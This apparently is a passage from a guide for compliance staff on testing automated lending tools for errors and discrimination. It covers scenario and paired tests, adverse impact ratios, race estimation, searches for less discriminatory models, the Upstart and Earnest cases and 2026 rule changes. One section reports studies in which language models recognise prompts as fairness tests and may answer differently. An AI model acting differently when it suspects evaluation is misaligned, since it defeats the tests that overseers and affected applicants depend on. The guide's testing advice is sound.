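Suppose the car-loan tool refuses applicants who score below 620, sends scores from 620 to 659 to an underwriter and approves the rest. Part of its scenario set might look like this:

| Kind of case | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | Nurse with a steady salary and eight years of punctual payments | Approval without referral |
| Near the cut-off | Three files that score 619, 620 and 621 | Refusal at 619, referral at 620 and 621 |
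| Missing data | The credit bureau does not respond | The application waits; no refusal |
| Contradictory data | Stated annual income of $4,500, payslip for $4,500 a month | Referral, with the contradiction flagged |
| Little credit history | 22-year-old whose only account is six months old | Referral, if the bank's policy is to judge such files by hand |
| Past complaint | Pensioner whom the old tool refused for having no wages | The pension counts as income |

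Cases near the cut-off take some work to create because testers cannot type in a score. They can add debt to a file in small steps until the score drops below 620, or ask an engineer to send invented scores directly to the software that applies the cut-off. The test set should also cover the boundaries of policy rules. If the bank requires three years since a bankruptcy, the set should include files one day short of three years, exactly three years and one day over, because programmers easily confuse "more than" with "at least".

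Applicants with little credit history should make up a larger share of test cases than of real applicants, because few of them appear in tests on past loans. A scenario test can show whether the tool sends them to an underwriter, as the bank intended, or refuses them because a field is empty, though it can't show whether they would repay.

Before the run, the testers write down the expected result of each case, including the reason a refusal letter should give. People tend to justify an output once they have seen it, so either refusing or approving the 22-year-old would seem reasonable afterwards. It also helps if two people write the expected results separately. If they disagree, the bank's policy is probably unclear, and an unexpected result may not be a software error.

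### What compliance staff can add

Compliance staff can contribute more to this kind of test than to any other before launch, because it requires knowledge of the rules and the complaints, and very little statistics. Developers usually take the expected result from the tool's specification. If the specification counts only wages as income, a developer expects the tool to refuse a pensioner and records a pass when it does. A lawyer who considers that rule unlawful would record the same refusal as a failure, because they expect the pension to count as income.

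Complaints are a good source of test cases because each describes something that has already gone wrong. Staff can remove the personal details and keep the feature that caused the trouble, such as two surnames, a recent move from abroad or income from three part-time jobs. Complaints don't capture every problem, though, because an applicant who received a plausible but false reason for a refusal is unlikely to complain. Underwriters and branch staff may know of problems that never reached the complaints file.

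### Checking the policy rules

Staff should check whether any policy rule uses a prohibited ground, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a lender may not legally hold against an applicant. The student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending practices (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One allegation concerned a "knockout rule" that automatically refused people because of their immigration status. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the rule applied to anyone who did not have at least a green card (US permanent residence).

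Two invented applications would have exposed this rule. Both applicants have a good income and a clean credit record, but one has a green card and the other a temporary work visa. If the tool approves the first and refuses the second, immigration status caused the refusal. Reading the list of policy rules may be quicker, but such lists can be incomplete, especially for purchased software. When lawyers write the expected result, they should settle whether the law allows a lender to use immigration status at all.

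The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate adverse action notices, so testers should use the same run to check that the second applicant's letter names the rule that caused the refusal.

### Checking the direction

For some features, everyone can agree in advance which way the score should move. For example, a higher income should not lower the score if nothing else changes. To check this, a tester takes one application, raises the income in steps and records the scores. In an invented example, an applicant scores 632 with an income of $50,000, 641 with $60,000, 617 with $70,000 and 655 with $80,000. The tool would refuse this person at $70,000 but refer them to an underwriter at $50,000. Perhaps the training data contained only a few borrowers like this one, and several of them happened to default. A dip like this barely affects the AUC, so the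 usual statistics would not reveal it.

Keeping other things equal takes some care. If the tool receives the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the tester has to recalculate it whenever debt or income changes. Otherwise the application contradicts itself, which may cause an odd score. The tester also needs a defensible reason to expect the score to move in a particular direction. More missed payments should never help an applicant, but a second credit card could indicate either experience or financial strain, so a test of its direction has no clear right answer.

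A computer can quickly repeat the check on 500 files at 20 income levels each, for a total of 10,000 runs. Developers can also constrain many kinds of model so that an increase in an input such as income can move the output in only one direction. The check is still necessary because the constraint applies only to the model, and a badly written policy rule can reverse the effect.

### Paired applications and what they miss

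In a paired test, staff create two applications that are identical except for one feature and compare the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

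An automated tool with a conventional model normally gives the same output for the same input. If it approves the male version of an application and refuses the female version, that one pair is enough to prove that sex made the difference. But most lenders do not feed race or sex into their models. Changing a field that the tool never reads cannot change the result, so a bank would learn nothing from a perfect score on these pairs. Paired tests are more informative where a name or photograph can affect the decision, for instance because an underwriter sees it.

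Other features can stand in for the one the tester changes. Suppose a tool ignores sex but refuses anyone with less than three years in their current job, a rule that excludes 30% of female applicants and 15% of male applicants. The tool passes every paired test, because changing "male" to "female" doesn't change the length of employment. Yet it approves at most 70% of the women and 85% of the men.

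In the Earnest case, the lender's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Comparing two invented applications that differed only in stated race would not have revealed the problem. Changing only the college would have shown that it affected the result, but not which groups were disadvantaged.

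Removing names does not solve this either. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex barely changed the differences in selection rates between groups. The models could still infer race and sex from the rest of the file.

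Sometimes no single feature is responsible for a gap between groups. Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the online lender Upstart, found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the lender's model acted as a close proxy for race, but it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants. Such a gap does not by itself establish discrimination. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) reports that race-blind underwriting systems approve minority applicants less often, and that observable risk factors explain most of the racial disparity in lenders' refusals. Lawyers need group-level measures, which the next section covers, to decide whether a gap calls for a justification.

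### Why language models need repeated runs

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate answers to prompts. Lenders do not normally use them as stand-alone scoring models. According to *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), language models tend to predict credit risk less well than established methods when the data come in tables, but they can extract information from documents and pass it to a conventional model. A mistake or bias in the extraction then affects the score.

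The same application can get different answers from such a tool. Testers usually set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, but this often reduces the variation without removing it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial services by repeatedly sending them identical prompts. Twelve changed at least one classification, ten of them within a single day. Consistency varies by model. In the finance tasks of *LLM Output Drift* (2025), two small models gave fully consistent output, while a much larger one was consistent only 12.5% of the time with the same fixed settings.

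One run per case is not enough. If a tool approves a borderline applicant in 90% of runs, a single run will probably show an approval, and even ten runs will all show approvals about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Compliance staff should ask how many times the testers ran each case and how often each decision came up. They should also decide in advance what counts as a pass. A tool that approves the same person 18 times out of 20 is arguably failing, whether or not approval is the right decision.

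A model can give nearly the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, but a different one when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found this in some models that selected genes from experimental data, although the rewording may also have shifted the emphasis slightly. Besides repeating prompts, testers should therefore vary the wording of the bank's instructions and of any text by the applicant that the tool reads.

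*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used real consumer finance complaints to measure how the applicant's wording affected AI decisions. AI models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact, and three AI systems decided on a remedy. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons. Some rewrites altered a fact, but decisions still differed among those in which two independent AI checkers found no material change. However, the systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to style.

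The average gaps between groups in Priest's study were much smaller, at most half a percentage point. A tool can therefore treat groups almost equally while treating individuals arbitrarily, so a test report should list the two results separately.

When testers compare paired applications, a single pair with different decisions proves little, because a language model might also have changed its decision in a rerun of the same file. Testers have to run many pairs and count how many favour each group. Gao and his co-authors ran 24,024 pairs of résumés through GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The decisions differed in 1,396 pairs, with 953 favouring the White-sounding name and 443 the Black-sounding one. Random variation alone would have split them roughly evenly.

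### Experiments on race in lending and hiring

The best-known experiment of this kind on mortgages dates from April 2024, and its models are now several generations old. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2024) took 1,000 real American loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

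The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, about the same effect as a credit score 120 points lower. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger for applicants with weaker credit. The model did pass a direction check, as higher credit scores led to more approvals and lower rates.

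Real lenders would rarely state an applicant's race in a prompt, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with names that most people associate with one race. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10. They also tried seven other models, all of which suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and most of which recommended approval less often. One of these, Claude 3 Opus, gave a usable answer to nearly all prompts about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants. Testers who discard missing answers would overlook that difference, which could make some people wait longer for a decision.

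Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap by about 60%. Instructing it to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, reducing the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by about 30%.

Later studies found that instructions like these can fail in more realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models to avoid bias when screening résumés. In a simple test, the gaps between groups nearly disappeared. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or sex, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

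Gao and his co-authors found a similar change of direction across 14 models. The only model from 2023 favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3 points. Compliance staff should therefore look for gaps in both directions, since a preference for either group is unequal treatment.

Two 2026 studies that covered lending found no clear racial gap in the decisions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also tested their method by adding artificial gaps to the data. It recovered the larger gaps well but was unreliable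 for the smallest. A bank can do the same by adding a known penalty for one group to a copy of its tool and checking that the test detects it.

Tripathy and Buckmann, researchers at the Bank of England writing in a personal capacity, ran 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications through Google's Gemma 3 model and found no racial gap either. But they could measure a difference between Black-sounding and White-sounding names inside the model. Amplifying this difference at a sensitive point in the calculation changed nearly all of the decisions they were trying to change, although mainly in one direction. They also showed that changes to the prompt could create a bias against Black applicants without openly asking for one, so a clean result applies only to the prompt that the testers used.

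Model developers have worked hardest on race and sex, so gaps may be more likely for other features. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose features that might influence decisions, then tested them on seven models in hiring, loan and university admission tasks. They found effects of English proficiency and formal writing, which earlier manual studies had not covered. In the loan task, adding one sentence about religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Compliance staff could use such a method to extend their list of features to test, then judge which effects are a legal problem.

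### When a model recognises a test

Some language models recognise that a prompt is a test, and this may change their answers. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. A test this obvious cannot detect a racial preference, but the ties do not show that the models were suppressing one, because they gave the same description just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

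The wider evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether a note about a donation would sway models' answers, and found that telling the models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference in compliance of more than 1%. Measured gender bias also changes when a prompt looks like a test, and *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the models may have seen many similar tests in training.

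Under either explanation, testers should make invented applications look like real ones, with ordinary formatting and realistic variation in income and history, and should spread the two applications in each pair among other files. In the rankings where Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by also varying the quality of the applications, the models labeled it a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

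### What a pass rate means

Suppose the tool passes 194 of 200 scenarios that staff chose by hand instead of drawing from real applicants. A launch paper will probably report a pass rate of 97%, and a committee may wrongly conclude that the tool makes mistakes on about 3% of applicants. The pass rate depends on which cases staff choose, so if they add 800 easy ones and the tool passes them all, the rate rises to 99.4% although the tool has not changed.

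The problem behind a failed test case can affect almost none of the bank's customers or a large share of them. One failure might involve a rare type of visa, while another might occur because the tool ignores the second income in every joint application. The committee therefore needs a list of failures, with the cause of each and an estimate of how many real applicants it could affect. To estimate the tool's overall error rate, staff would have to draw a random sample of real applications and decide the correct result for each.

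Even passing 200 out of 200 cases shows only that the tool did not make the mistakes the testers thought to look for. A later section explains what error rate is compatible with such a result. The result is weaker evidence if the developers have seen all the cases, because they may have corrected those cases without fixing the underlying cause. Compliance staff can guard against this by withholding some cases from the developers until the final run.

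## Testing for unequal outcomes between groups

A tool can pass every paired test and still refuse one group far more often than another. To find such gaps, testers run thousands of real past applications through the tool and compare the results by group. They usually start by reviewing the model's inputs. Then they measure gaps in outcomes and ask whether a business need justifies any large gap. Finally, they search for a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model that meets the need about as well with a smaller gap. The steps after the input review follow the legal test for disparate impact. In July 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes federal rules on consumer credit, removed that test from its regulation on lending discrimination, but it remains in other laws.

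### Reviewing the inputs

Few lenders feed race or sex into a model, so reviewers look for inputs that stand in for them. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a close proxy as an input whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. An input can therefore correlate with a protected characteristic without being a close proxy. Length of credit history, for example, is closely related to age, but a tester can check whether it also predicts default among borrowers under 62. If it does, the model is not using it merely to separate older applicants from younger ones. Relman Colfax found inputs in Upstart's model that could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but no evidence that this was the main reason they helped to predict repayment.

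A lender can often change a risky input instead of deleting it. Some lenders cap credit history at 120 months, so that the model treats ten years and forty years alike. Upstart stopped grouping applicants' colleges by average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted how the model treats colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above average overall. Relman Colfax did not test whether these changes affected the gaps between groups.

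Newer models can also combine several harmless inputs into a close proxy for race. Relman Colfax's method examined inputs individually and could not detect such combinations, so teams still need to measure outcomes even when no single input raises a concern.

### Measuring the gap

For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

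For interest rates, credit limits and other amounts, testers use the standardised mean difference. It divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary:

standardised mean difference = (average of the protected group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation for everyone

Suppose the bank runs 10,000 past car-loan applications through its new tool, with these invented results:

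| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate | Average interest rate offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 2,000 | 1,080 | 54% | 9.6% |
| White applicants | 8,000 | 5,760 | 72% | 9.0% |

The adverse impact ratio is 54 ÷ 72, or 0.75. If the interest rates have a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, the standardised mean difference is 0.6 ÷ 2.4, or 0.25. Testers also check whether chance could explain a gap. With this many applicants, chance alone would seldom produce a gap in approval rates of more than about 2.3 percentage points, and the gap here is 18 points.

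Relman Colfax investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 or the standardised mean difference was above 0.30, provided chance was an unlikely explanation. Under these thresholds, the bank would investigate its approvals but not its prices. Yet on a $15,000 loan over five years, the extra 0.6 points cost a borrower about $260, so a gap below the threshold can still matter to borrowers.

Compliance staff should ask for both approval rates and interest rates by group, because a lender's maximum interest rate can move a gap from one to the other. A lender with a low maximum refuses risky applicants, so the gap appears in its approval rates. If the maximum is high, the lender approves more of these applicants but charges them more, and the gap appears in its interest rates.

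### What the four-fifths threshold leaves open

A better-known threshold for the ratio is 0.80, or four-fifths. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, developed it as a rule of thumb for hiring and promotion. Relman Colfax chose the stricter 0.90 because a lender can change an automated model and predict the effects fairly precisely, which is much harder with most hiring tests.

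Neither figure determines whether a gap is lawful, and a low ratio does not by itself prove a violation. Courts do not apply the four-fifths rule uniformly even in employment cases. In 2009, a federal court in New York accepted evidence of disparate impact even though some of the gaps would have passed the rule. American appeals courts also disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that a gap is large, or only that chance does not explain it.

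The ratio can also understate a disparity when a tool approves nearly everyone, so staff should look at refusal rates too. If a tool approves 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.92, which passes both thresholds. But the tool refuses 10% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants, so Black applicants are five times as likely to be turned away.

The result also depends on which applicants the test counts. If the minimum-income rule removes people before the test starts, the ratio leaves them out. Relman Colfax excluded applicants who failed the minimum requirements of all of Upstart's partner banks, because its task was to assess Upstart's model. A bank that wants to know the effect of its whole tool has to include applicants who fail its minimum requirements. Advertising mainly to people who are likely to qualify can hide a gap even before anyone applies.

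Equal approval rates can hide poor lending decisions. Caro and colleagues point out that a lender could equalise the rates by approving members of a protected group at random. It would then lend to some people who cannot repay and refuse others who can. The researchers want regulators to weigh equal outcomes against equal accuracy, and show that improving one can worsen the other. A test report should also state, for each group, how many approved borrowers defaulted and how well the model ranked them.

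### Estimating race from surname and address

Mortgage lenders in the United States collect data on applicants' race, but most other lenders have none. They estimate it, commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. For each group, the computer multiplies two numbers:

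share of people with this surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in this neighbourhood

It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans. For white Americans and for each of the other groups, the figure is 1 in every 100,000. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood figure gives 0.60 for white, 1.40 for Black and 0.05 for other groups. Dividing each result by their total gives the applicant a 68% probability of being Black, 29% of being white and 2% of belonging to another group. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

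Testers can use these probabilities in two ways. Some set a minimum, often 80%, and leave out anyone who does not reach it for any group, which would exclude this applicant. Others, including Relman Colfax, use the proportional method, which counts this applicant as 68% of a Black applicant and 29% of a white one. Relman Colfax did not test for gaps affecting American Indian, Alaskan Native or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable.

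The proportional method can make a gap look smaller. For example, a tester might have 1,000 applicants who each have a 90% probability of being Black and another 1,000 who each have a 10% probability. All the applicants are either Black or white, and the probabilities are correct on average. In both sets, the tool approves 50% of Black applicants and 80% of white ones, so the true ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.63. But the tester sees only that the tool approved 530 people in the first set and 770 in the second. Weighting these approvals by probability gives rates of 55% for Black applicants and 75% for white ones, a ratio of 0.74. The gap shrinks because the method counts some white applicants' approvals towards the Black rate and some Black applicants' approvals towards the white rate.

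An 80% minimum can have the opposite effect and overstate the gap, because the people who meet it are not typical of their group. Suppose 400 of a bank's 1,000 Black applicants live in highly segregated neighbourhoods, where the tool approves 45% of them. The other 600 live in mixed neighbourhoods, where it approves 65%. The overall approval rate for Black applicants is 57%, compared with 75% for white applicants, so the true ratio is 0.76. If the method classifies only the first 400 as Black, the measured ratio falls to 0.60.

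A bank that also grants mortgages can measure the error by calculating the ratio for its mortgage applicants twice, once with their estimated race and once with the race they reported. This is only a rough guide to the error for car loans, because the applicants may differ, but it is better than assuming there is no error. Comparing two models is usually safer than relying on either ratio alone if the bank tests both on the same applicants, because similar errors then affect both results.

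### Deciding whether a gap is justified

Once testers find a large gap, the lender has to identify the business need behind it. Relman Colfax considers predicting default accurately a likely candidate, but the law on what counts as a legitimate need in lending is unsettled.

It helps to examine each rule and input behind the gap separately. For example, the rule from the previous section refuses anyone with less than three years in their current job. If borrowers with two years in a job repay as reliably as those with four, the bank can hardly defend the rule. A bank that has always enforced it may need repayment data from a credit bureau, or a small trial, to find out whether they do.

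Business teams often respond that the gap disappears when they compare only applicants with the same credit score. This comparison is useful for checking whether human underwriters treat similar people alike. For an automated model, it can hide a gap that the credit score itself causes, so Relman Colfax measured gaps without such adjustments. Even when a credit score is a legitimate input, another score might predict default equally well with a smaller gap.

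### Searching for an alternative

The traditional search removes one input, retrains the model, measures accuracy and gaps between groups again, and then repeats this for the next input, so 20 inputs require 20 new models. This can miss inputs that carry the same information, because removing either one changes almost nothing while the other remains. Twenty inputs can form about a million combinations, so newer searches use software to find promising ones and can train thousands of candidate models. Relman Colfax's search also varied each model's hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Another technique, adversarial debiasing, trains the model using feedback from a second model that detects gaps in the first.

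The bank should decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Some lenders reject an alternative model if its K-S, the measure of separation explained earlier, is more than 5% below that of the existing model. If the existing model has a K-S of 38, the alternative needs at least 36.1. The invented candidates below all approve the same share of applicants, because otherwise a model could improve its ratio by approving more people.

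| Model | K-S | Ratio for Black applicants | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 38.0 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| A: one input removed | 37.8 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| B: four inputs removed, settings changed | 37.0 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| C: six other inputs removed | 36.6 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| D: ten inputs removed | 33.5 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Model D loses too much accuracy. Model C nearly closes the gap for Black applicants but creates a new one for women. Relman Colfax would reject it for that reason, and would also reject a model that predicted risk much less accurately for another group. Model B is therefore the best choice. Its ratio for women is slightly worse than the existing model's but still far above 0.90, and rejecting it over this small change would deny Black applicants a substantial improvement.

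The 5% limit is easier to defend if the bank applies it consistently. Some banks accept a 5% drop in K-S when they test a new model on a later period. Such a bank will struggle to argue that the same drop makes a less discriminatory model unusable. Compliance staff can ask for the validation policy and compare its limit with the one used to reject less discriminatory models.

The more models a bank compares on holdout data, the more luck tends to inflate the best result. If 1,000 candidates all had a true ratio of 0.80, and random error typically moved each result by 0.01, the best would appear to reach about 0.83. The effect is smaller when the bank tests all the models on the same applicants, because their results share much of the error. Even so, the bank should measure the chosen model's ratio and accuracy again on applications it did not use in the search, preferably from a later period.

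### The dispute over Upstart's model

The most detailed public account of such a search comes from Upstart. In 2020, two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns about its use of education data. The three parties then appointed Relman Colfax to monitor the lender's model. The monitor found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants and searched for alternatives. It focused on two, which it compared with the existing model:

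| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Ratio for Black applicants | Higher, figure not published | At least 0.90 |
| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lending partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised its direct income, while the banks and investors behind the loans would have borne the expected loss. These profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which puts any model with different predictions at a disadvantage. The monitor's analysis suggested that all three models overestimated defaults.

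Model 2 did as well as the existing model at predicting default alone. Model 4 wrongly flagged fewer people who went on to repay, but it missed more of those who defaulted. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the underlying model before the analysis was finished, so neither alternative went into use.

The monitor also tested whether a loss of accuracy persists on later loans. It trained a simpler model on loans from before December 2018, along with an alternative with smaller gaps between groups. On held-out loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, the difference was only 0.4 points, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets.

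This evidence is encouraging but limited. The monitor chose which inputs to remove using data up to early 2021, so the alternative benefited from information about the later loans. The test also included only people who had received loans, and it did not use Upstart's full model. It compared accuracy, so it does not show whether the smaller gap between groups would also have lasted.

The parties never agreed on when an alternative is good enough. The monitor calculated how much the existing model's average error would vary by chance between sets of test data. The typical variation was 10 points, so the monitor accepted any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points worse. It argued that Upstart had already accepted this uncertainty when it launched the model, so the company could not call the same level of performance inadequate in a fairer model.

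Upstart compared both models on the same data and measured the difference directly. Doing so detects small differences more reliably because an unusually difficult set of loans affects both models. Upstart argued that the monitor's method would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and that its business depends on accuracy because investors supply the capital.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate. But with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and developers built the existing model specifically to do well on this measure. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, warns that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, however elaborate its testing.

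The monitor's limit has a weakness too, because it depends on how the testers divide the data. With Upstart's usual 15 or more test sets instead of five, the limit would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed. The monitor thought this narrower limit was probably too strict. If the limit were based on money, such as the largest acceptable fall in expected profit, the bank would at least have to state what accuracy is worth to it.

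Upstart rejected the monitor's standard for accepting alternatives but adopted nearly all its other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce gaps, but the monitor did not verify this claim. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

### What Massachusetts said Earnest should have tested

While Upstart and its critics argued about how to test, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accused the student lender Earnest of not testing at all. The office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact, test the effect of individual inputs, or review decisions that its underwriters made by hand. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any.

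The college default rate shows why the second test matters. Earnest used it until September 2017 as one of several inputs in a scorecard for refinancing student loans. A test of the whole model might have revealed a gap without identifying the cause. Removing the default rate, rescoring past applicants and comparing approvals and prices by group would have shown how much it contributed to any gap.

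The third test examines human decisions. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice overrule its model on approvals and prices, without a written policy on how to make or record exceptions. According to the state, some applicants with similar finances received different results. Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate such decisions. A model trained on human decisions instead of repayments can score as highly accurate even if it has only learned to copy the underwriters' biases. Compliance staff should therefore ask what outcome a model was trained to predict.

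The company's policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair-lending rules. The state alleged that no employee ever sent the officer such a certification.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of its models and their test results. The state described the lack of tests and policies as unfair or deceptive practices under state consumer protection law, so that claim does not depend entirely on federal lending rules, which have since changed.

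### The law since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and the CFPB's Regulation B sets out the details. From 1977, the regulation recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". In 2020, the CFPB required Upstart to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models. In 2023, a CFPB official called rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives a critical part of compliance, according to NCRC's *CFPB Puts Lenders & FinTechs On Notice*.

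The agency has since reversed its position. Its new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by using neutral criteria as deliberate proxies.

The dispute is mainly about the wording of the statute. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other laws, and that the original regulation relied on legislative history instead. Its opponents reply that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court relied on the same kind of wording when it recognised disparate impact in employment law (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). They also accuse the agency of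 abandoning decades of settled interpretation without good reason.

Two suits are pending. In one, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination and so have a commercial interest in the result. BLDS also worked on the Upstart monitorship. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the final brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq (2026). According to the same article, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the majority may well agree with the CFPB.

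Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue the rule, according to The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

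Lenders that relied on the rule may still have a defence if a court strikes it down, because ECOA protects creditors who act in good faith and in conformity with an official rule. The National Law Review describes this defence as potentially substantial but uncertain. Courts normally ask whether a lender followed specific instructions, and the new rule contains none on disparate impact.

The defence covers only disparate-impact claims under ECOA. Lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages and other housing loans, and under some state fair-lending laws. A bank might therefore face such a claim over its mortgages under federal law, but over its car loans only in certain states. If it uses similar models for both kinds of loan, it has good reason to test both models.

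The new rule's ban on deliberate proxies could also affect the search for alternatives. It covers neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. Someone could argue that a bank breaks this rule when it removes inputs specifically to raise one group's approval rate. The bank could answer that it applies the same criteria to everyone and is removing an unnecessary barrier. Its lawyers should settle their position before the search begins and record the business reasons for the chosen model.

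## How compliance staff can understand a tool well enough to challenge it

A lawyer who receives a K-S statistic of 38 or an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 can ask a useful question about it only if they know roughly how the tool reaches its decisions. This takes less mathematics than many lawyers fear. They need to be able to describe the model in their own words and notice when a developer's answer doesn't fit that description, but they don't need to be able to rebuild it.

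### What a non-specialist should be able to state

Seven items cover most of what staff need. The answers below are invented for the car-loan tool.

| Item | An adequate answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides car loans of up to $40,000; nobody has approved it for other products |
| What it predicts, and what that stands in for | Falling 90 days behind within 24 months, which stands in for "will not repay" |
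| Whose data it learned from | People to whom the bank lent between July 2022 and June 2023, few of them under 25 |
| Which inputs matter most | Missed payments, share of card limits in use, length of credit history |
| Where the cut-off lies, and why | 620, where the predicted default rate is about 9% and lending stops being profitable |
| Where it is known to fail | People with less than a year of credit history; people with irregular income |
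| What would count as failure | Defaults a fifth above forecast, a ratio below 0.90, or letters that give a false reason |

People tend to skip the second half of the second item. A borrower who falls behind during an illness and later repays everything counts as a default, while one who pays on time by skipping the rent counts as a success. The gap can be wider in other fields. A benefit agency may say that its tool predicts fraud when the tool predicts which claims investigators would find to be wrong, and was trained only on claims that somebody had chosen to investigate.

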